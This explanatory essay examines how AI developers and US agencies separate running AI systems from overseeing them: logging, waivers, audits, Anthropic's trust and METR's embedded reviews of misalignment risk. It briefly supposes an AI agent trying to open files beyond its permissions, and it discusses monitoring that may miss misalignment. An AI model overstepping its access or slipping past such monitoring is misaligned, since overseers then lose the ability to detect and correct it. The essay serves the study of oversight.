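Logs are becoming more important as AI systems do more of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic's policy includes a plan for models that could automate AI research. The company would collect records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published principles. It calls this "eyes on everything". Anthropic's August 2026 risk report already has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models.

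The person who runs such a system decides which actions to record, how long to keep the records and who can read or delete them. The German judges in the X-FAB case counted similar decisions among the means of processing.

These technical choices can affect later safety investigations. For example, storage is nearly full a few days before a large training run, so the lead stops recording failed commands, which take up a lot of space and seem to be of little use. Three weeks later, a researcher suspects that an AI agent has been trying to open files it has no permission to see. The lead now has to report that there is no evidence of misconduct, but any such attempts would have been failed commands, which the lead had chosen not to record.

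A missing record is harder to spot than a bad filter. Somebody can attack a filter again and see it fail, but if nobody recorded anything for a week, it can look as if nothing happened. The infrastructure lead may also be one of the people whose actions the logs are supposed to record. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic proposes that, for the most capable systems, controls or monitoring should restrict even the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees", who very likely include an infrastructure lead.

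Still, there are good reasons to doubt that this is a conflict. Many infrastructure leads have no say in what a model is for or whether the company releases it. If the security department decides what to record and the lead only keeps the machines running, the lead resembles a technician who installs what others have chosen. Under the Bavarian regulator's reasoning, such a technician would probably not have had a conflict. Keeping logs also resembles keeping the register of processing operations, which the Working Party allowed DPOs to do.

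An overseer also needs access to evidence. If they have to ask the infrastructure department for every record, they may wait for days and will see only what that department hands over. Giving the overseer control of the logs solves this problem, but read-only access to all the records would work just as well.

Whether the lead can safely analyse the logs depends mostly on whether they can alter, delete or stop the records without anyone else finding out. If a copy of each record goes immediately to a store the lead can't change, and a colleague outside the department hears about every change to what the system records, the lead could safely analyse most of the logs. They should still not investigate their own use of the system or an outage they caused.

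Anthropic's October 2024 security plans included several of the necessary controls. The security team would review infrastructure changes, more than one person would have to authorise access to a model's weights, and the main security logs would go to a central store. Under these plans, an infrastructure lead could no longer switch off the recording of failed commands without the security team knowing. But if the change went ahead, the security team would have approved it, so its head would be the wrong person to investigate what the missing records might have shown.

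## Government agencies: chief AI officers, inspectors and evaluators

US federal agencies use AI in decisions that can have serious consequences, such as which veterans should get a call from a clinician because they may be at risk of suicide. Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who both promotes the use of AI and manages its risks. By contrast, Congress has barred inspectors general, who investigate agencies, from running the programmes they investigate.

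### What a chief AI officer does

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI first required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, described the role in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. The officers were to coordinate their agency's use of AI, promote innovation and manage the risks.

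The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Chief AI officers kept both halves of the job. Among other duties, they must:

- promote the adoption of AI throughout the agency
- advise the head of the agency on AI, including how much to spend on it
- oversee whether the agency follows the rules on AI risk
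- set up a process for deciding which uses are "high-impact" and for monitoring them
- set up an independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts the risk.

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, health or access to public services.

The emphasis of the chief AI officer's role has moved towards promoting AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a fact sheet of 7 April 2025 that describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The consultancy ML Strategies notes that they still have to reduce the risks of high-impact AI.

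OMB has since issued rules on AI contracts, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, but it doesn't appear to have replaced M-25-21. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A few chief AI officers are now "chief SI officers" as a result, though some agencies were still using the old term in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

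### Who can waive the safeguards

M-25-21 sets minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. An agency must test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system.

The chief AI officer can waive one or more of the requirements for a particular system after concluding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Officers can't delegate this power to their staff. They must confirm every year that each waiver is still justified and report new ones to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

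Chief AI officers could also grant waivers under the 2024 memorandum. The 2025 version added an exemption for pilot projects, as Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?*. A small, temporary pilot can go ahead without the full safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies it.

A chief AI officer can waive the minimum safeguards, which makes the officer partly an approver. A DPO only advises and has no such power. The independent review is one of those safeguards, so a waiver might even remove it.

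Having to publish waivers should discourage careless ones. But OMB, which receives the reports, has also told agencies to adopt AI faster, so it may not object to a waiver that helps them do so.

### When the chief AI officer also runs the computers

The best count of chief AI officers with second jobs comes from Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. They searched the public records of 266 federal agencies and found 80 named chief AI officers as of 20 October 2024. Of these, 71 (89%) held another senior post. Chief information officers, who run an agency's computer systems, made up 29%, and chief data officers made up 15%.

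The 89% figure doesn't show how many officers had a conflict of interests, because that depends on what other post each one held. The count is also two years old and leaves out agencies that hadn't publicly named their officer. A more recent survey by the Data Foundation and Deloitte found that 30% of responding chief data officers were also chief AI officers in 2025. But GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reports that the survey went to only 189 people and 12% replied. The 30% figure is therefore based on about two dozen answers at most.

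The practice continues. In October 2026, the Commerce and Labor Departments each had one person serving as both chief information officer and chief AI officer, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. At the Federal Trade Commission, the chief SI officer was also acting chief information officer and chief data officer. M-25-21 expressly allows such appointments if the person has significant expertise in AI.

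Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants software to flag suspicious claims. The chief information officer picks the supplier, decides which records the software can read and connects it to the payment system. As chief AI officer, the same person must then make sure that somebody reviews the software and that the agency monitors how often it flags honest claimants.

The contract for the old system runs out in six weeks, but testing the new one would take three months. The chief AI officer could waive the tests because the agency can't stop paying benefits, and by then that might be the right decision. But the chief information officer caused the problem by starting the purchase too late, and someone else might have asked whether the agency could extend the old contract.

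A chief information officer who also served as chief AI officer would fail the purposes-and-means test. The chief information officer decides how the agency runs the system and perhaps what it is for, while the chief AI officer oversees whether it is safe. The Bavarian regulator's objection to an IT manager serving as DPO applies almost unchanged. The case of a chief data officer is less certain, because keeping a catalogue of the agency's datasets wouldn't create a conflict, but choosing the records that train a fraud detector would.

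Making the chief AI officer a full-time post would solve only part of the problem, because the officer would still have to promote AI. If the agency head judged them by the number of new systems, they would have a reason to waive tests even for software that somebody else had bought. The European federation of DPOs treats promoting AI and controlling its risks as incompatible jobs, but the US government assigns both to the chief AI officer.

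The best defence of M-25-21 is that it doesn't rely on the chief AI officer for the independent check. Every high-impact system needs an impact assessment, and a reviewer "who has not been involved in the development" must check the assessment for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to give that decision to someone answerable for the project's results.

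This is close to the DPO model, in which an independent person advises and a manager decides. It also improves in one respect on the 2024 arrangement. According to Langevin, the chief AI officer or an advisory board carried out the independent evaluation under M-24-10, so an officer who was also chief information officer could have evaluated systems their own department ran.

But the rule on reviewers has gaps. A chief information officer who buys finished software may have had no part in its "development", even though they chose it and decided how to use it. The reviewer may also work for the chief information officer. M-25-21 doesn't give reviewers the protection from instructions and dismissal that the GDPR gives DPOs, and it doesn't give them a direct reporting line to the head of the agency.

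### Small agencies and large ones

The chief AI officers Wang and colleagues interviewed disagreed about holding a second job, largely according to the size of their agency. At large agencies, some saw benefits in a full-time post, because the work includes answering questions from Congress and the press as well as managing AI. At small agencies, there might not be enough work for a full-time post. Most agencies had little money for the role. Apart from the Defense Department, those that requested funds for it asked for an average of $270,000, which would pay for very few staff.

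Taka Ariga, who held three posts at once at the Office of Personnel Management, told GovCIO Media & Research that combining jobs can speed up decisions and make responsibilities clearer. But Ariga also said that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not".

Large agencies have some protection against a chief AI officer's conflict of interests. M-25-21 requires 24 major departments and agencies, but not smaller ones, to have an AI governance board. The agency's second-in-command leads the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board must include people responsible for privacy, civil rights and legal advice, who can question a chief information officer's plans.

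The General Services Administration, which buys and manages technology for much of the government, also has an AI safety team that reviews potentially high-impact uses. Waiver requests go to both the chief AI officer and a board of senior leaders. But the chief AI officer, who is also chief data officer, co-chairs that board, so the second approval is only partly independent of the first.

A small agency, such as the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency in the justice system, can still use AI for serious decisions. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions about parole or supervised release. Langevin found in March 2026 that the agency was still working out its waiver rules and the procedures of its AI governance body. The agency said it didn't expect to grant any waivers.

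An agency with three AI systems may not need a full-time chief AI officer. But if one of those systems helps decide who goes back to prison, that system needs as good a review as it would at a large department. Finding a reviewer could be hard, because M-25-21 says the reviewer must come from "within the agency". If an agency has two AI specialists and both worked on the system, it may have no suitable reviewer.

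### Why inspectors general may not run programmes

Inspectors general audit federal agencies and investigate waste, fraud and abuse in them. Congress has created 70 of these posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

*Title 5 Government Organization and Employees*, the part of the US Code that now contains the Inspector General Act, lets the head of an agency transfer related offices and functions to its inspector general. But *5 U.S.C. § 422* forbids transferring "program operating responsibilities". For example, the inspector general of a benefits agency can investigate whether it paid people who weren't entitled to money, but can't take over the job of deciding who gets paid.

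The bar also matters when the agency's own work consists of inspections. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board could not take over routine audits of whether railroads were paying the right taxes. Those audits were part of the programme, and the inspector general's job was to check whether the board was doing them properly.

The wording goes back to a scandal over waste at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In 1976 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended putting the department's auditors and investigators under one official, who would report directly to the secretary and have "no program operating responsibilities". Two years later, a Senate committee explained that managers who control the audits of their own programmes have an "inherent conflict of interest".

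The Senate committee was worried about managers controlling auditors. The bar on transfers prevents the reverse problem of auditors becoming managers. Without it, an agency head could weaken a troublesome inspector general by putting them in charge of a failing programme, so that they would have to investigate their own work.

If inspectors general can't run programmes, somebody else has to manage the programmes' risks. In an agency that uses AI, project managers test the systems and the chief AI officer oversees compliance with the rules. The inspector general can later examine whether the waivers the officer granted were justified. An inspector general who had designed the waiver process would be less able to say it was too lax.

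In the three lines model, the inspector general belongs to the third line and the chief AI officer mostly to the second. This limits what AI companies can copy. A company that bars its only safety officer from all operational work still needs other people to build safeguards and track risks. An inspector general also can't block a launch and may not examine a system until long after it goes into use.

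The bar on running programmes is only one source of an inspector general's independence. They also hire their own staff, have access to the agency's records and report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the agency head must, in most cases, pass the report to Congress unaltered within seven days. A DPO's right to report to top management is weaker, because top management may have caused the problem being reported.

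Inspectors general also handle sensitive records, so it matters who checks them. The Belgian authority objected that Proximus's DPO could not independently supervise the audit department that the DPO also headed. In the US, inspectors general's offices review one another's work, and a committee made up mostly of inspectors general handles allegations against their colleagues.

Keeping inspectors general out of operations does not prevent a president from dismissing them. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent personnel actions have raised doubts about whether inspectors general can be as independent as Congress intended, and that staff cuts appear to have affected some offices.

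### The Atomic Energy Commission

Inspector general offices also have rules about individual inspectors' personal conflicts. The Treasury's office (Treasury OIG) lists examples such as having helped to prepare or authorise the records under inspection, or looking for a job with the organisation. If an inspector once approved a programme's accounts, the office can send a colleague instead.

Replacing the inspector doesn't help if the institution itself has conflicting aims. Suppose a government agency must both expand an industry and keep it safe. It can give the two jobs to different people, but both still work for the same boss, who may have promised ten new factories by the end of the year. A safety official with no involvement in the factories may still feel pressure to approve them.

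The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem. From 1954 it was responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear power industry and licensing reactors. In 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the staff who developed and promoted nuclear technology, and gave the regulatory staff their own director. But the director still reported to the commissioners, who were responsible for both promotion and regulation.

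By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the commission of putting the growth of nuclear power ahead of safety. At long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a damaged reactor from overheating, experts from the commission's own laboratories questioned whether its safety rules were strict enough. These experts worked for the same institution as the people who wanted more reactors.

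Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The two bodies began work in January 1975 under different leaders.

The split didn't change everyone's habits, partly because many of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced regulation. This suggests that new reporting lines may take years to affect how people judge risks. It doesn't show that the split was a mistake, since nobody knows how the undivided commission would have handled the same plant.

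A separate regulator, like any approver, can also be too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. This required the regulator to consider those benefits without again making it responsible for developing the industry.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

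The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the government. Memorandum M-25-21 covers only the AI that agencies use themselves, so it doesn't apply to CAISI's work on public tests and standards.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a new mandate, which may have grown since. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main contact in the government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It was also to compare American AI with foreign rivals, help the US lead in setting international standards, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

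Many of these tasks complement each other. A developer can sell a model more easily if a respected laboratory has tested it, and people who design good tests are well placed to write standards. Companies may also be more willing to share models before release with an agency that serves as the industry's point of contact.

CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation fits less well with its testing. Suppose CAISI finds that a popular American model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent, and a foreign government is considering strict rules for such models. Publishing the result would help that government justify them. An honest tester would still publish it if security allowed, but CAISI's leaders would then weaken the argument they are supposed to make against such rules.

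Comparisons with foreign rivals raise a similar concern. In autumn 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. That may well be right, but CAISI is supposed to help American AI succeed, so it had a reason to welcome the result. Independent confirmation would be stronger evidence than a second CAISI report, and other researchers can test many of DeepSeek's models because the company publishes their weights.

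The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission is imperfect. The commission could grant or refuse a licence, while CAISI's 2025 mandate gave it no power to stop a release. A biased CAISI report would do less direct damage than a biased licensing decision, provided that companies and other agencies did their own checks. But a nuclear company had to deal with the commission, whereas an AI developer that disliked CAISI's findings could end a voluntary agreement. CAISI would therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with developers even if it had no promotional tasks.

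The government could give the job of opposing foreign rules to trade officials, who already promote American exports. CAISI's testers would then no longer have to argue against regulation that their own findings might support. But if the trade officials were also in the Commerce Department, the secretary would still be responsible for both jobs, much as the atomic energy commissioners were after 1961.

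## Arrangements short of full separation

A start-up, a small agency or a company with only one expert on biological risks may have to let the same person run systems and oversee them. It can still assign particular decisions to someone else. A safeguard is useful to the extent that it prevents overseers from reviewing their own work, for example by having another person judge their choice of filter.

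### How organisations manage a DPO's conflicts

The Article 29 Working Party suggested listing the posts that a DPO may not hold. This works well when a company is choosing a DPO. If "head of IT" is on the list, the company will not appoint its head of IT, who would have to review their own choice of servers. The list is less useful after the appointment, because a DPO who starts with no other duties may take over the customer database when a colleague leaves, without any change of title. A list of decisions the DPO may not make would work better here. If it includes what data to collect, who can open it and when to delete it, the DPO has good grounds to refuse to take over the database.

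A declaration that the DPO has no conflict of interest does not take any decisions away from the DPO. At most, it makes somebody check for conflicts before signing. The Belgian bank had a conflicts policy long before it had a full-time DPO.

A deputy can take over specific reviews in which the DPO has a conflict of interest. At the Luxembourg insurer, the chief risk officer, as deputy, took over the review of the compliance department's data. A superior's countersignature would have left the DPO's own assessment in place. The regulator did not have to say whether deputies alone would have been enough, because one of them had become DPO before it ruled.

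As with the stand-in under the British bill, the organisation can't rely on the DPO to notice every conflict of interest, or on a deputy to criticise their boss. It should decide in advance which matters go to the deputy, and the deputy should not depend on the DPO for promotion.

Hiring an outside DPO removes far more of the conflict of interest. Article 37 of the GDPR allows an organisation to appoint a DPO under a service contract, and someone who has never worked there has taken none of the decisions under review. But the DPO then depends on a client, as the auditors in Gujarat did before the reform. The ban on dismissing DPOs for doing their job covers contractors too, according to the Leistritz judgment, but it is hard to prove that a company let a contract run out because it disliked the advice. Outsiders may also have little time. A contractor who works 1,600 hours a year for forty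 clients averages 40 hours for each. The outside DPO who stepped in at Telenor still complained of poor access to top management.

Article 37 also allows public bodies to share a DPO, and a corporate group to appoint a single DPO if every establishment can easily reach that person. Five small councils that could each afford a DPO for one day a week could together employ one full-time who runs nothing at any of them. Sharing within a corporate group is riskier, because group companies often work for one another. The Berlin DPO oversaw one company's customer data while running two sister companies that handled that data.

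### When the overseer would always have to step aside

Recusal, or stepping aside from a particular decision, works when conflicts are rare. Suppose the head of marketing at an online shop is also its DPO, and 45 of the 60 projects that need a review each year come from marketing. A deputy would have to review those 45. The deputy would then be doing most of the DPO's work without the title or the right to report directly to the board, and the shop would do better to make the deputy the DPO and the head of marketing the deputy.

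AI development makes recusal harder still, because one decision can affect many later models. Suppose a research lead chooses the rewards for training a model in January. Colleagues build a better model on top of it in June, and in September another team uses that model in a product for schools. The lead did not work on the school product, but anyone who reviews it properly may have to check whether the January rewards taught the model to tell people what they want to hear. At a company with one main model, the lead would have to step aside from nearly every important review.

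A waiting period can also leave overseers reviewing their own work. Professional standards presume that internal auditors lack objectivity about any activity they ran in the previous twelve months. A research lead who moved into oversight and waited a year might still find that the company's newest model uses their training methods.

Stepping aside also doesn't remove a manager's influence over the replacement reviewer. The reviewer may need computing time and help from engineers, and the research lead may control both. If so, the company has to give someone else the power to grant them.

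### Commitment 8 of the EU code of practice

For AI developers, the EU has proposed a division of roles in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter deals with "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for these risks into four roles:

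- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board, or to another independent body, which supervises how the company assesses and reduces the risks.
- *Ownership* belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage those risks and pass parts of the task to the managers below them.
- *Support and monitoring* belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who helps the owners and checks what they do.
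- *Assurance* belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

The third role has a condition much like the DPO rule. The executive who supports and monitors must not also be responsible for core business that may create systemic risk, such as research or product development, so a head of research can't hold the role. The condition depends on the executive's duties, whatever their title, and applies without any proof that they have been biased.

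The code is weaker than the GDPR in other ways. It presumes that a company has allocated its responsibilities properly if it follows this scheme, so a company could still defend a different one. The scheme also doesn't specify who approves a release. A company could let its chief scientist approve models as an owner of the risks and have a chief risk officer monitor the result. A Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) at Anthropic who also leads research could fit the scheme in the same way, provided that another executive did the monitoring.

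Smaller companies get easier terms. A single board member can take on oversight, and the company needs only one executive for support and monitoring, who does not have to meet the condition about core business. Article 38(6), by contrast, applies equally to a company with a dozen employees and to a telecoms company. Easing the terms is practical, but it allows a small company's head of research to monitor their own research, leaving the board member as the main check.

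Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets companies decide how to organise assurance and who provides it. A developer could hire a team of auditors or pay an outside firm.

### What internal audit could take over

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that developers should have an internal audit team to look for risk management that doesn't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the danger than it gets from executives. The team could also receive reports from whistleblowers, which would help an engineer at Anthropic who wanted to complain about a weak test and didn't know whether the RSO had accepted it.

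An audit team, rather than the person who approves releases, would judge whether the approval process worked. That person would still decide which models to release, because auditors who approved a model could not audit the approval.

Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which auditors could work. Model audits would check whether tests reveal a model's real abilities and whether its filters withstand attacks. These audits provide the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people invent new attacks. System audits would check the surrounding systems, including logs, access controls and responses to incidents. Governance audits would check who can stop a release and who can override a refusal. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

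A lapse at Anthropic shows why the middle level matters. The company first released models protected by filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Attacking the filters would not have exposed this, because they may have worked well wherever they were switched on. An auditor who asked for a list of every route to the model and checked each one for a filter could have found the gap within days. The safeguards staff could have done the same, but the people who decide where to install a filter are likely to check only the places they already thought of.

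Both papers acknowledge that internal audit has limits. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture it. They might do so without giving an improper order, for example by keeping the audit budget small or offering auditors their next job in a product team. An auditor who wants such a job may then postpone auditing the release gates and choose a less contentious subject, such as travel expenses. Capture is harder if the board appoints the head of audit, sets the budget and approves the list of audits. That protection is weaker where founders run the company and help choose the board, and Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's concern about independence in founder-led companies.

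Audits also depend on the auditors' skill, as Schuett notes, and they slow other people's work. They can come too late as well. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who reviewed the release process once a year would be looking at about three releases that had already happened.

Auditors who are employees can see company secrets with less risk of a leak, but an outside firm may find it easier to criticise the company. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. Some might be allowed to read training records only in a secure room. The chief audit executive would then decide what the outsiders saw, which is another reason for the board to choose that person.

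### Anthropic's trust and its outside reviewers

Anthropic has built some outside checks around its RSO. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up with trustees who had no financial stake in the company. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust must approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports and can also demand an outside review.

The trust's approval of reviewers removes one kind of self-review. Without it, the chief executive and the RSO could choose who judges a risk assessment they had approved, and could pick someone known for favorable reviews, much as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. The trust doesn't usually take over the decision on whether the risk is low enough.

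The ban on financial interests in Anthropic covers the reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors. These people also may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company. The reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. These rules restrict personal interests more than Article 38(6) does.

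A full outside review is compulsory only if the risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The board, the trust, the chief executive or the RSO can each declare that the second condition holds, so no single executive can prevent it. The first condition is the weak point, because Anthropic itself determines whether a model is highly capable, and the chief executive and the RSO approve the report that contains this conclusion. They therefore help to decide when a review of their own work is compulsory. The trust can remedy this, if it is willing, by using its right to demand a review at any time.

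About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The check doesn't cover the substance of decisions, so it could reveal that the RSO had failed to send a decision to the board, but not that the decision was wrong.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

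METR's best-known criticism of Anthropic came five days later and did not draw on the new access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They worked under older terms that let the company block publication, but Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after showing the company a draft.

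Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes was low, having called it very low in February. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

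It matters why a model's risk is low. If a model is safe only because it lacks the ability to cause harm, the next version may not be safe, whereas good safeguards might last longer. An approver who needs only a "low" rating to release a model could overlook this difference, and would have little reason to re-examine an argument that already supports release.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's staff and its RSO had presumably seen those examples too. This is only one review, which they called relatively lightweight, but in it outsiders found fault with evidence that insiders had accepted. In May,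 METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another part of the February report, agreeing with its conclusion about automated research but finding the evidence inadequate.

Wider access let METR examine more evidence, but little more of it reached the public. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders would have had particular reason to want to see that evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

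The other November paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that sets a threshold and also judges whether its own product has reached it is reviewing itself at both steps. METR's access lets it give a second opinion on the judgment.

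Before the access began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules for reviewers cover relatives, partners and people who share a home, but not friends who share a workplace.

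Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR is closer to a DPO, who also can't block anything, but METR lacks a DPO's legal protection against dismissal. The essay goes too far on independence, since the October review criticised Anthropic sharply when the company could have suppressed it. That is good evidence that METR has been candid so far, but it can't show how METR would behave if it were about to lose access for being candid.

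Because of METR's work, Anthropic is no longer the only informed judge of its own risk assessments. But the company still decides whether to release a model and how much of METR's evidence anyone else may see.

### The same five decisions at two developers

Two hypothetical developers, one with 30 employees and the other with 3,000, can illustrate how far these measures go. Both want to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The smaller company has one safety engineer, who builds the filters and is the only employee who understands the biology. Hiring a second full-time specialist would increase its staff by more than 3%, while the larger company could assign 30 people to oversight using 1% of its staff.

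| Decision | 30 employees: who decides | Who checks | 3,000 employees: who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to reward the model for in training | Research lead | Safety engineer | Head of research | Chief risk officer |
| Which dangers to test for, and what counts as a pass | Safety engineer | Outside evaluator | Testing team | Internal audit, with outside specialists |
| How strict to make the filters | Safety engineer | Outside evaluator | Head of safeguards | Testing team |
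| Whether to release the model | Chief executive | Outside director | Chief executive | Board risk committee |
| What activity to log | Infrastructure engineer | Safety engineer | Head of infrastructure | Internal audit |

The safety engineer at the small company has operating duties and also oversees safety, so a rule like Article 38(6) would forbid the arrangement. But the engineer never checks their own decisions, because they review the training rewards and logs, which other people chose, and an outsider reviews the tests and filters.

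Suppose two weeks before the release, the outside evaluator gets a dangerous answer from one attack in five. The safety engineer had loosened the filter after customers complained. The engineer can explain that choice but doesn't decide whether it was good enough. The evaluator's report goes to the chief executive and the outside director at the same time, so a chief executive who still wants to release the model will have to justify that to someone who has read the report.

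Under this arrangement, the safety engineer reviews the research lead's rewards but also needs the lead's help with the filters. The table does not show this dependence, which gives both colleagues a reason to be lenient with each other even if neither reviews their own work. The company could borrow a method from the Gujarat experiment and pay the evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the engineer's reviews. Because the evaluator depends on the company's fee, the outside director should choose the evaluator and approve the payment.

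At the larger company, the testing team would probably find the same fault in the filter, and because the filter isn't theirs, they would have no reason to defend it. But their finding has to go through the chief risk officer to reach the board committee, and someone along the way may replace "one attack in five" with "some residual risk". The testers should be able to send their report to the committee unedited, as a DPO can report directly to top management.

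If the small company can't find a competent evaluator, it has no substitute, because nobody else on its staff can judge the filter. It might then offer the model only to a few vetted customers, or delay the release. Having only 30 employees is a good reason to divide the checks differently, but it doesn't reduce the danger to the people a biological weapon would harm.
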